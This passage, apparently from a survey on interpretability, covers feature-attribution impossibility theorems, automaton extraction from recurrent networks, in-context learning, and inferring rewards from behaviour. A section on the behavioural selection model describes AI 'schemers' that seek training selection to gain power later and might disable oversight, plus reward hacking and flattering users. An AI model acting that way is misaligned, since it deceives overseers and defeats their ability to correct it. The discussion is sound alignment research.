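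It is harder to say which method explains a real network best. Han and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to predict life expectancy from 20 national statistics. They altered the features that each method rated least important and measured how much the prediction changed. The methods that switch features off or scale them did best when the researchers set those features to zero, while SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best when they added Gaussian noise. This kind of benchmark therefore mostly measures how closely its alterations resemble the method's.

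### Attributions that fit opposite behaviours

People use attributions to answer questions such as whether a higher credit score would raise an applicant's chance of a loan. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines when attributions can answer such questions. Its theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output at x and the average output over a chosen set of baseline inputs. In the example above, 0.3 and 0 add up to 0.8 − 0.5. A method is linear if, whenever the network is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the family that includes KernelSHAP, have both properties.

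Suppose the applicant's score is the only feature, its value is 10, and the baseline is a single input, 0. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(10) − f(0). If f(10) = f(0), the attribution is zero whether the model's output rises or falls as the score passes 10. In either case, changing f(0) can produce any other attribution without changing how the model behaves near 10.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for any number of features and any pair of local behaviours. Suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to tell rising models from falling ones. Let s be her chance of recognising a rising model in the worst case, and t her chance of recognising a falling one. The theorem states that

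$$s+t\le 1$$

which a coin flip already achieves. It holds under two conditions. The feature must be able to vary around x, with some of the baseline lying outside the range that the question concerns. And the class of possible models must include every function that shows the behaviour in question near x and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Linear models do not, and for them an attribution does reveal how the output responds.

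The theorem concerns the worst case, so it leaves open whether training produces such models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for the simple functions f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign in more than a quarter of cases when the baseline is suitably chosen. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared attributions with the actual effects of changing a feature by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat chance on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks learn simpler functions on the tabular data.

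Their alternative is to query the network at many altered inputs and observe how its output changes. This also requires assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change. With ten features and a limit of 1, about 20,000 queries detect over 90% of the models whose output changes by more than 1% when the features change by 5%, with no false alarms. Assuming the same limit would not make SHAP or Integrated Gradients reliable. The queries succeed because they measure the behaviour the user is asking about.

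*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about local explanations in general. If the network's function may be complex, a single local explanation implies nothing definite about that function. The explanation becomes informative only with an added assumption that the function is simple or that the explanation stays the same for nearby inputs.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to individual features cannot model certain very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes attributing to groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers rankings of correlated features by importance. If a dataset gives people's height in both inches and centimetres, two equally accurate models may rely on different columns. A ranking of the two columns must then either change from one model to the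 other or be unfaithful to one of them. The only way to avoid this is to leave the two columns unranked.

A linear stand-in describes only how outputs respond to inputs, not the computation between them, even when it fits perfectly. The film classifier might compute the sentiment of "bad" and then reverse it, or it might have memorised the phrase "not bad". Both mechanisms can produce the same four probabilities, and so the same weights in the linear model.

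### Finite automata

A finite automaton at least contains steps. It is a sequential machine of the kind Moore studied, here with yes and no as its only outputs. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns such a machine from two kinds of query. A membership query returns the machine's yes or no answer for a given string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine is correct and, if it is not, returns a string on which it fails.

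The algorithm treats two strings as leading to the same state until some continuation shows a difference. Suppose the unknown rule is that the number of 1s must be a multiple of three. The learner asks about the empty string, 0 and 1, and gets yes, yes and no, so there must be at least two states. The strings 10 and 11 also get a no, so they seem to lead to the same state as 1. The learner then proposes a two-state machine that answers yes until it reads a 1 and no from then on.

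This machine is wrong, and the reply gives 111 as a string on which it fails. The learner had assumed that 1 and 11 lead to the same state. But adding a 1 to each gives 11, which gets a no, and 111, which gets a yes. So the learner now also records what happens when it adds a 1:

| String so far | Answer | Answer after one more 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no |
| 1 | no | no |
| 11 | no | yes |
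| 111 | yes | no |

There are three different rows, and 111 has the same row as the empty string, so the machine returns to its starting state after reading 111. The next proposal has three states and is correct. Each proposal is the smallest machine that fits the answers so far, and each failure adds at least one state. If the smallest correct machine has n states, the learner therefore needs at most n proposals.

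In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) use a trained recurrent network to answer a learner's queries. Membership queries are easy, since the researcher runs the network on the string. Equivalence queries are hard, because without a usable bound on the number of states, no finite set of tests can confirm that a proposed automaton matches the network. Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second, rough automaton by dividing the space of the network's activations into a finite number of regions and treating each region as a state. If the two automata classify some string differently, they run the network on that string. If the learner's proposal is wrong, the string is a counterexample for the learner; otherwise the rough automaton is wrong, and they divide its regions more finely.

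They report that the method extracts accurate automata even from networks with large state vectors in which small differences matter. But the two automata can agree without matching the network, because the regions may be too coarse to show a remaining difference.

Three different rows in the table prove that the network keeps at least three situations apart, since otherwise it could not answer differently later. The extracted automaton does not show how the network stores them. Weiss and colleagues use activations to look for counterexamples, but the learner builds its states only from yes-or-no answers. It therefore arrives at the smallest machine with the observed behaviour and leaves out any redundant states in the network.

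An automaton also gives an answer for strings of every length, including lengths at which the network hasn't been tested, where their answers may differ. For example, checking whether parentheses are balanced requires counting how many are still open, and no finite number of states is enough for every nesting depth. Any automaton fitted to a network that performs this task is therefore right only up to some depth. The network will also fail at some depth because its numerical precision is limited, but there is no reason to expect it to be the same depth.

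### A list of known algorithms

Sometimes researchers have a short list of procedures that would solve the network's task, and they compare the network's outputs with those of each procedure. They have used this approach extensively to study in-context learning in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A model learns in context when it adapts its predictions to examples in its input without any change to its weights.

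In 2022 Shivam Garg and colleagues trained small transformers on linear regression problems. Each input contained pairs of x and y related by a hidden linear rule, then a new x for which the transformer had to predict y. The predictions were close to those of least squares, the standard method. The same year, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simplified transformer layer with suitable weights carries out one step of gradient descent, which engineers use to train networks by reducing their error step by step. They found that trained layers behaved much like this construction. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues found that the best match shifted between gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares depending on the number of layers and the noise. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues had already described in-context learning as Bayesian inference.

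These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the procedures can give identical answers. Ridge regression fits a line while penalising steep slopes. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), a line through the origin and a penalty of 1, its slope is

$$w=\frac{1\cdot 2+2\cdot 3}{1^2+2^2+1}=\frac{8}{6}\approx 1.33$$

Gradient descent on the same penalised error, starting from a slope of 0 with a step size of 0.1, gives slopes of 0.80, 1.12 and 1.25 after the first three steps and converges to 1.33. Bayesian regression also gives a posterior mean of 1.33, assuming a normal prior for the slope with mean 0 and variance 1, and noise of variance 1. We can therefore distinguish ridge regression from three steps of gradient descent by their outputs, but not from gradient descent that has converged. The remaining difference is in the intermediate steps, as it was for the XOR and the counter.

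Most of this evidence came from transformers trained only on regression. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) questions whether the account holds for transformers with ordinary pretraining, partly because of the effect of example order. Ridge regression gives the same answer in any order, as does gradient descent when each step uses all the examples. But language models' answers often change when the examples in the prompt are rearranged, so neither procedure can fully explain how those models behave.

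Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, ask why a transformer's behaviour matches different procedures at different points in training. They trained small transformers on mixtures of 4 to 4,096 tasks and compared them with two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that the current task is one of those seen in training. The generalising predictor assumes only that the current task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks.

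In one setting, each task is an urn with its own mixture of coloured balls. Suppose training involved only two urns, one 90% red and the other 10% red, and the transformer is then given a sequence of six red balls and four blue ones. The memorising predictor assigns the first urn 81 times the probability of the second, which gives the next ball an 89% chance of being red. The generalising predictor adds one imaginary ball of each colour to the count, which gives a 7/12, or 58%, chance of red.

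Wurgaft and colleagues model the transformer's prediction as a weighted average of the two. The weights come from the log odds of memorising against generalising after N training steps on D tasks:

$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

The memorising predictor's weight is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), so it is one half when η is zero. ΔL is its advantage in average loss on the training tasks. This advantage counts for more as training goes on, but less than proportionally, because networks do not learn equally from every example. The last term is a prior that penalises the memorising predictor for its greater complexity. A predictor's estimated complexity is the size of the smallest file produced when four programs compressed its code, together with any table of tasks it needs. A later section discusses how well this size measures simplicity.

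For each configuration of the experiment, they fitted only α, β and γ, using 80% of the combinations of N and D, and kept the rest for testing. Across 72 such comparisons, the predictions were close to the transformers' outputs, with a mean R² of 0.97 for linear regression, a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns, and a mean agreement of 0.92 for a classification task. Fitting a separate weight for every combination would have taken over 900 parameters in many of these cases and would have predicted nothing about new combinations.

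The formula also accounts for a puzzling observation from earlier work, that transformers sometimes learn to generalise and later lose the ability. Early in training the complexity penalty dominates, which favours the generalising predictor. Later the memorising predictor's lower loss outweighs the penalty. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

$$N^*(D)=\left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

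The exponent is greater than 1, so the time grows faster than the ratio in brackets. In runs of up to ten million steps, Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed that adding tasks delays the switch disproportionately, though the two slowest switches departed from the predicted times. They also found that wider transformers memorise more, which the model represents with a smaller β.

This is strong evidence about behaviour, obtained without access to the weights, but weaker evidence for the prior. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted β to the transformers' outputs, so the results support a trade-off of roughly this form and not a particular penalty. They acknowledge that their measure ignores how easily a transformer can carry out a given operation. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) describes a related learner that adopts each of two strategies according to its penalty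 relative to the other's. This learner can be good at both at once, whereas in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula a gain for one predictor is always a loss for the other.

The fit also does not determine the mechanism. A transformer could compute both predictions and average them, or it could carry out a single procedure whose outputs happen to fall between them. Wurgaft and colleagues state that they do not explain how the network weighs its solutions.

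### Predictions for unfamiliar inputs

Wurgaft and colleagues tested their formula only on sequences from the training tasks, and they name testing it on unfamiliar tasks as the next step. Such tests matter for any simpler model used to explain a network, because one that only reproduces behaviour the researcher has already observed is of little use.

A simplified model that matches a network on familiar inputs may not match it on new kinds of input. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on balanced parentheses and on code completion, then simplified their internal representations, for example by grouping similar activations. The simplified versions matched the originals better on familiar inputs than on tests of systematic generalisation. In some cases the original generalised where the simplified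 version failed, while in others the simplified version generalised better, so a researcher who relied on it would have overestimated the network's reliability.

Networks that behave alike on familiar inputs can behave differently on new ones, as Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string satisfied both of two rules or neither. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires correct nesting. All the transformers reached at least 99% accuracy, so either rule would have matched their behaviour on such strings almost perfectly. They were then tested on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers but is badly nested. Some accepted these strings and others rejected them, depending on the number of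 layers, the training settings and the random seed.

Looking inside the transformers helped where more data of the familiar kind would not have. Some attention heads, the components that determine which earlier symbols a transformer draws on, responded differently to positions at which more parentheses had closed than opened. Transformers with such heads usually followed the nesting rule. But when Li and colleagues disabled the heads, they found that some kinds had made transformers less likely to follow the rule, so the heads were useful for predicting what a transformer would do but were not the mechanism behind it.

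### Something not on the list

A third group of transformers in this experiment followed neither rule. On the unfamiliar strings, they answered yes if the first symbol was an opening parenthesis and no otherwise. They cannot have used this shortcut on familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. All had one layer and were trained without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is a remnant of early training that the transformers learned to suppress only on familiar inputs.

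Suppose a researcher had considered only the two expected rules and counted how many of the unfamiliar strings a transformer accepted. She would have found that it accepted some but not all, and might have concluded that it mixes the two rules. Li and colleagues found the shortcut because they compared the pattern of answers, string by string, across many transformers.

Any list of hypotheses therefore has an implicit last entry, "something else", which statisticians call the catch-all. Giving it a prior is easy, but Bayes' rule also needs the probability that each hypothesis assigns to the data, and the catch-all assigns none until someone says what the something else is. Suppose two listed algorithms have priors of 0.4 and 0.1, the catch-all has the remaining 0.5, and the algorithms give the data probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05. The odds between the two algorithms are 16 to 1 whatever the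 catch-all may be. But the probability of the leading algorithm is not settled:

| Treatment of the catch-all | Probability of the leading algorithm |
|---|---|
| Left out | 94% |
| Gives the data a probability of 0.01 | 89% |
| Gives the data a probability of 0.3 | 34% |

Comparing the candidates with each other cannot show that the list is complete, but a researcher can also check whether the best candidate fits well in absolute terms. Wurgaft and colleagues did this for the early part of training, when their transformers resemble neither predictor. In linear regression, for example, a transformer may at first give the same average answer to every input. For each stage of training, they computed the mixture of the two predictors that best matched the transformer, and they applied their formula only once the remaining error had fallen close to its minimum. They chose the cut-off by judgement,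 at 10% or 20% above the minimum depending on the task. A check like this detects a missing hypothesis only if that hypothesis predicts different outputs from the candidates on the inputs tested, so it would have missed the first-symbol shortcut on the familiar strings of parentheses.

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, has defended using specific models even when the catch-all is more likely to be true. For example, he would always bet on "something weirder" when the question is whether an AI system chooses its actions by an explicit search through the options. But he considers that answer close to useless because it covers too many possibilities to predict anything. A specific model can predict behaviour well even if it is wrong about the mechanism. He recommends building several models on independent assumptions and trusting the predictions on which they agree.

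One objection is that plausible but wrong models can make badly wrong predictions. Almost any reasonable model will do when the details of the mechanism hardly affect the outcome, but a wrong model misleads when they matter. Hubinger accepts this and regards agreement between models as the safeguard. The parentheses experiment partly supports him. The counting rule and the nesting rule both classify a string with unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses as invalid, and the transformers were almost always right about such strings. The failures came on strings for which the two rules give different answers. But this was an easy test of the shared prediction, because strings with unequal numbers made up half of the training data. Agreement is also worth less if the models share an assumption. Predicting a transformer's behaviour from either rule assumes that it applies the same rule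 to unfamiliar strings as to familiar ones, which the first-symbol transformers did not do.

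## Inferring goals from behaviour

Attributing a goal to a complicated system can be a simple way to model it. Someone who knows that a chess program plays to win can predict many of its moves without knowing how it finds them. As a claim about mechanism, attributing a goal is more specific. It implies that the system contains a variable that represents how good an outcome is and helps determine what the system does.

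Researchers usually write a goal as a reward function R(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to each step from state s through action a to state s′. A policy π specifies which action to take in each state. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy with the highest expected total reward, where a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with a policy, or a record of actions, and searches for a reward function that explains it.

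Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published early inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms in 2000, pointed out that the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour has a trivial solution. If the reward is zero at every step, all policies earn the same total, so every policy is optimal and the zero reward fits any behaviour. They avoided this solution by adding an inductive bias, looking for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

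### Different rewards, same behaviour

Ruling out the zero reward still leaves many others. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change which policies are best. Neither does potential shaping, which adds a term to the reward for each step:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Φ can be any function of the state that is zero wherever the task ends. Suppose an agent moves left or right along a row of three rooms, the task ends in the left one, and γ is 0.9. Setting Φ to 10 in the middle room and 0 in the other two gives the following rewards:

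| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| From the right room to the middle | 0 | 9 |
| From the middle room to the left | 1 | −9 |
| From the middle room back to the right | 0 | −10 |

The shaped rewards rank paths in the same order as the original ones, even though they suggest an agent that likes the middle room and wants to avoid the left one. For example, walking straight from the right room to the left earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original rewards and 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9 under the shaped ones. The amount Φ adds when the agent enters a room cancels the amount it subtracts when the agent leaves, so only Φ's value for the starting room remains, and that is the same for every path from there.

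Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what several kinds of data leave undetermined, even in unlimited amounts. Besides shaping, they describe a transformation that redistributes reward among the possible results of an action. If an action has two equally likely results, rewards of 1 and 1 have the same expected value as rewards of 100 and −98. The most general change that leaves the optimal actions alone allows any function Ψ as the new value of each state, provided that

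$$\mathbb E\big[R_2(s,a,S')+\gamma\,\Psi(S')\big]\le\Psi(s)$$

with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. The other actions must fall short of Ψ, but by how much is free.

| Unlimited data on | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| The actions of a perfectly rational agent | Everything that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The actions of an agent whose mistakes become rarer, by a known formula, as they become costlier | Shaping and redistribution |
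| Comparisons between any two possible stretches of behaviour, with mistakes that follow a similar formula | Only the rewards for steps that cannot happen |
| The same comparisons without mistakes | At least the scale of the rewards as well |

An agent or judge who makes mistakes reveals more than one who doesn't, because how often they choose the worse option shows how much worse it is, not just which option is better. But this extra information depends on the assumed formula for the mistakes, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people's behaviour is unlikely to follow it exactly.

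Most of this ambiguity is harmless to someone who only wants an optimal policy in the same environment, because the same actions are optimal under all the remaining reward functions. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes. If the second result of the action above becomes certain, one reward function gives 1 and the other gives −98. Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution alone can give the expected reward any value for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. Observing the agent in several environments reduces the ambiguity.

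### The planner and the reward

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption because people depart from rationality in systematic ways. They divide an agent into two unknown parts, a reward R and a planner p. The planner maps a reward to a policy, so it contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

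Consider an agent that goes left at every junction. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward | What would help the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: chooses the action with the highest reward | Going left is good | More chances to go left |
| Anti-rational: chooses the action with the lowest reward | Going left is bad | Someone to stop it from going left |
| Fixed rule: "go left" | None | Nothing |

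Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem generalises the last row. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces the policy from the reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Observing the agent in more situations would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

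Because of this ignorance, a helper trying to act on the agent's behalf can serve it badly. A policy's regret is the gap between its total reward and the highest total reward achievable. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever policy the helper adopts, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret.

### Why a simplicity prior does not help

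Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this result still applies when simpler hypotheses receive a higher prior, although results of this kind usually do not. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of an object.

Their argument starts from the observation that any fitting pair also yields a program for the policy, which applies the planner to the reward. If that instruction takes c₁ bits, then

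$$K(\pi)\le K(p,R)+c_1$$

for every fitting pair. Conversely, the policy yields several degenerate pairs at little extra cost. One consists of the planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero. Another has a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A third reverses the signs of both parts of the second. If building such a pair takes c₂ bits, then

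$$K(\text{degenerate pair})\le K(\pi)+c_2\le K(p,R)+c_1+c_2$$

So no fitting pair, including the one that correctly describes the agent, can be more than c₁ + c₂ bits simpler than the degenerate pairs. This conclusion requires a programming language in which the conversions are short. A later section discusses how simplicity depends on the language.

The same reasoning applies to opposite goals. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of any reward before passing it to p. Then −p with the reward −R produces the same behaviour as p with R, and this second pair takes only slightly longer to describe. If the two sign changes add three bits to the description and each extra bit halves the prior, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the original pair, and no further observation of the agent can change them.

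The last step in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is a conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. They support it with three considerations. First, a reasonable pair has to quantify each human bias, while the degenerate pairs contain no information about bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and with the order of questions, so the policy alone cannot determine them. Third, nobody has found a simple procedure for deriving a reasonable pair from behaviour, despite a long search. In a talk about the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to make people fully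 rational, so that every decision anyone has ever made was the best one available.

Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Penalising only the reward's complexity favours a fixed rule with no reward, while penalising only the planner's complexity favours an agent that values doing exactly what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that count running time, and find that the fixed-rule pair takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses one of them in some states and another in the rest.

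### Normative assumptions and replies

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions, which the theorem implies they did not learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann cite as a promising example a method that starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit an agent with systematic biases. The starting point restricts which planners the method is likely to find.

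One reply is that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, which few people accept. A physicist could write the whole history of the universe into the laws of nature and leave the initial conditions blank, and this degenerate theory would be nearly as simple as the simplest correct one. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, points out that if two physical theories make the same predictions, either can be used to make them, so it doesn't matter which is more probable. Two rewards that predict the same behaviour are not interchangeable for someone who wants to give the agent what it wants, because one reward may imply that the left-going agent needs more left turns and the other that it needs fewer.

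A stronger reply to the conjecture is that the reasonable pair could be very complex and still be the simplest, because human behaviour is itself very complex. If the brain worked by passing a reward to a planner, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might do the same, which would make the reasonable pair the simplest. The inequalities above allow for this, since they show only that the degenerate pairs come close. The strength of the reply depends on the constants. A gap of three bits leaves a serious chance of getting the sign of every preference wrong, while a gap of thirty would make the odds about a billion to one against this error.

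The brain may also not be divided into a planner and a reward. The simplest program for a person's behaviour might have dozens of interacting parts, and an observer would have to decide which to count as what the person wants and which as obstacles to getting it. This would support Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion for a different reason, because the planner-reward pair would not describe a mechanism.

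Armstrong and Mindermann consider looking inside the agent. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one hand that Bob could hold would beat hers, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. The two rewards are opposites, but a short program for each produces the same call. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half.

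We could tell which Alice we have by reading the program, but only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. Brains and neural networks have no such labels, so the researcher has to supply them through the alignment map described in earlier sections. Access to the internals therefore replaces an assumption about Alice's rationality with an assumption about what her internal variables represent. The second assumption is easier to test, because the researcher can change the variable thought to hold her estimate and check whether she folds instead of calling.

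### Recovering the training objective of a language model

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict people's preferences and the language model then learns to produce text that scores well. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover such a reward from a model's outputs. They took two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and trained them to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then treated non-toxic outputs of the trained model as good examples and toxic outputs of the original as bad ones, and looked for a reward function that scores the good ones higher:

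$$\hat R(o)=w\cdot h(o)+b$$

Here h(o) is the original model's internal representation of a text o, and the method fits only w and b. The restriction to weighted sums of those internal features is a hard constraint.

The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues report that both slightly outperformed the classifier that supplied the original reward. This is a reason for caution, since a faithful copy of the training reward would also copy its errors. The accuracy shows that the method found a good detector of toxicity, which is not quite the same as finding the objective behind the models' outputs.

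They also used the recovered rewards to retrain the original models. The table gives the percentage of test prompts for which the models produced toxic text.

| Model | Before training | Trained on the original reward | Trained on the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

This is good evidence that the recovered reward can replace the original for the smaller model, but weak evidence for the larger one, because the original training had hardly changed the larger model's behaviour.

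Joselowitz and colleagues' experiment illustrated the ambiguity of IRL. Over 60 rounds of fitting, they obtained 60 reward functions. They compared eight of the good ones, which classified sentences about equally well, but some heavily penalised toxic text while others heavily rewarded non-toxic text. They see this variety as a strength because it could reflect the range of human preferences. In this experiment, however, a single classifier had defined the reward, so the variety arose because the data were compatible with several reward functions.

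Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, address the ambiguity by computing a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. Their rewards are again weighted sums of features φ(o) from a fixed network, and their prior for the weights θ is a normal distribution centred on zero, which treats all features alike. For each pair of outputs, the probability that the trained model's output o⁺ is better than the original model's output o⁻ is

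$$P(o^+\succ o^-\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\alpha\,\theta\cdot(\phi(o^+)-\phi(o^-))\right)}$$

where α is a fixed constant. They process the data in rounds, using the distribution from each round as the prior for the next. If the distribution narrows, they count this as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking, and if it widens, as a warning that the form of the reward may be wrong.

That warning can hardly ever sound. Bou and colleagues approximate the distribution by an independent normal distribution for each weight. At the optimum of their fitting procedure, the variance of weight j satisfies

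$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{j,\text{new}}^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_{j,\text{old}}^2}+\alpha^2\sum_i \mathbb E\big[P_i(1-P_i)\big]\,\Delta\phi_{ij}^2$$

where P_i is the probability above for pair i and Δφ_ij is the difference between its two outputs in feature j. The sum is never negative, so the variance can't grow, even if someone decided which output in each pair was better by tossing a coin. The narrowing shows that data have come in, but not that the true objective belongs to the class.

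Their other checks are more informative. One adds irrelevant keywords to prompts and measures how much the plausible rewards differ in scoring the resulting outputs. The scores should differ more on such unfamiliar inputs, and if they stay close, that suggests the inferred reward relies on a shortcut. Another check trains the original model on the average inferred reward. Bou and colleagues report that this reduces toxicity about as much as training on the true reward does. But Skalse and colleagues' results imply that many different rewards would pass this test as long as the prompts stay similar.

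Both experiments relied on information that an auditor may not have. Bou and colleagues and Joselowitz and colleagues had outputs from the same model before and after training, and they knew the correct answer because they had chosen the objective themselves. Their methods can therefore test whether a trained-in objective is recoverable in a form suitable for further training, but not whether the model represents that objective internally. The methods also offer no comparable check for unintended goals. Numerical rewards may also be a poor format for such goals. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* proposes "inverse constitution learning", which would reconstruct a model's implicit principles in words from its behaviour, explanations and internal traces.

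### Motives that training does not distinguish

Training can also favour several goals equally. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioural selection model treats training as a process that selects "cognitive patterns", the parts of an AI system's computation that drive its actions. A pattern is more likely to survive if the actions it causes during training lead to it being selected. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of pattern that are likely to survive for this reason.

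Fitness-seekers aim for selection or something closely tied to it, such as reward. Schemers have some other long-term goal and seek selection because it will later give them the power to pursue that goal. Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to work in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that passes only the known tests.

If training selects one behaviour most strongly, the best reward-seeker, the best schemer and the best kludge will all produce it. For instance, all three would exploit errors in how a task is scored, which researchers call reward hacking, so observing it in training doesn't show which of them is responsible. Their behaviour may differ after deployment. A capable reward-seeker might find new ways to obtain reward, and a schemer might disable oversight, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently.

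As with the parentheses transformers, the same behaviour fits several explanations, which here are motives rather than rules. The behavioural selection model doesn't assign probabilities to the three kinds of motive. Some researchers try to estimate them from knowledge about training, by counting how many of its possible outcomes have each kind. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also points out that the model leaves out other influences on an AI system's motives, which may change as the system reflects on them or through cultural processes among AI systems after deployment. These influences could matter more than selection in training.

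### Whether a system has a goal at all

Everything so far assumes that the system has some goal. Matt MacDermott and colleagues measure how goal-directed a system is towards an outcome by how well we can predict its choices if we assume it is optimising for that outcome. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese at every turn of a maze scores much higher than one that wanders at random.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. Some of their objections concern odd cases, such as a maze with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Every path is then optimal for reaching the black hole, and whether the mouse counts as seeking it depends on how the researcher sets up the model. Other objections concern interactions between agents. When two mice compete for the cheese, one may move away from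 it as a bluff or because it has a poor sense of smell. Interpreting that move requires modelling what each mouse believes about the other, which soon becomes intractable.

Rajcic and Søgaard's more basic objection is that a goal can be described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or an end to its hunger. Looking inside the system doesn't avoid the choice of description, because a researcher who trains a classifier to detect goals in a network's activations must first decide which goal to assign to each example. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system.

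This conclusion doesn't make all goal ascriptions equally good. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that always runs to the north corner behave alike while the cheese is in the north corner, but differently once the researcher moves it. If the mouse follows the cheese, it might still want any food rather than cheese in particular. To test that, the researcher has to think of putting another food in the maze.

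## How flexible the mapping from network to algorithm may be

A researcher who can record and change every activation in a network still has to decide which activations stand for which variable, as with Alice's program in the poker example. The class of alignment maps she allows for matching activations to variables is a hard constraint. A narrow class may exclude the correct map, while a wide one may allow maps to algorithms unrelated to how the network works.

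### Rocks and automata

Philosophers of mind debated the same problem in the 1980s and 1990s. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, and John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. Putnam's construction works for any object that never returns to exactly the same state. For example, given the input 110, the running XOR passes through the states 0, 1, 0 and 0. If we observe a rock at four moments, we can map its state at the second moment to 1 and its states at the other three to 0. Under this mapping, the rock goes through the states of the XOR in the right order.

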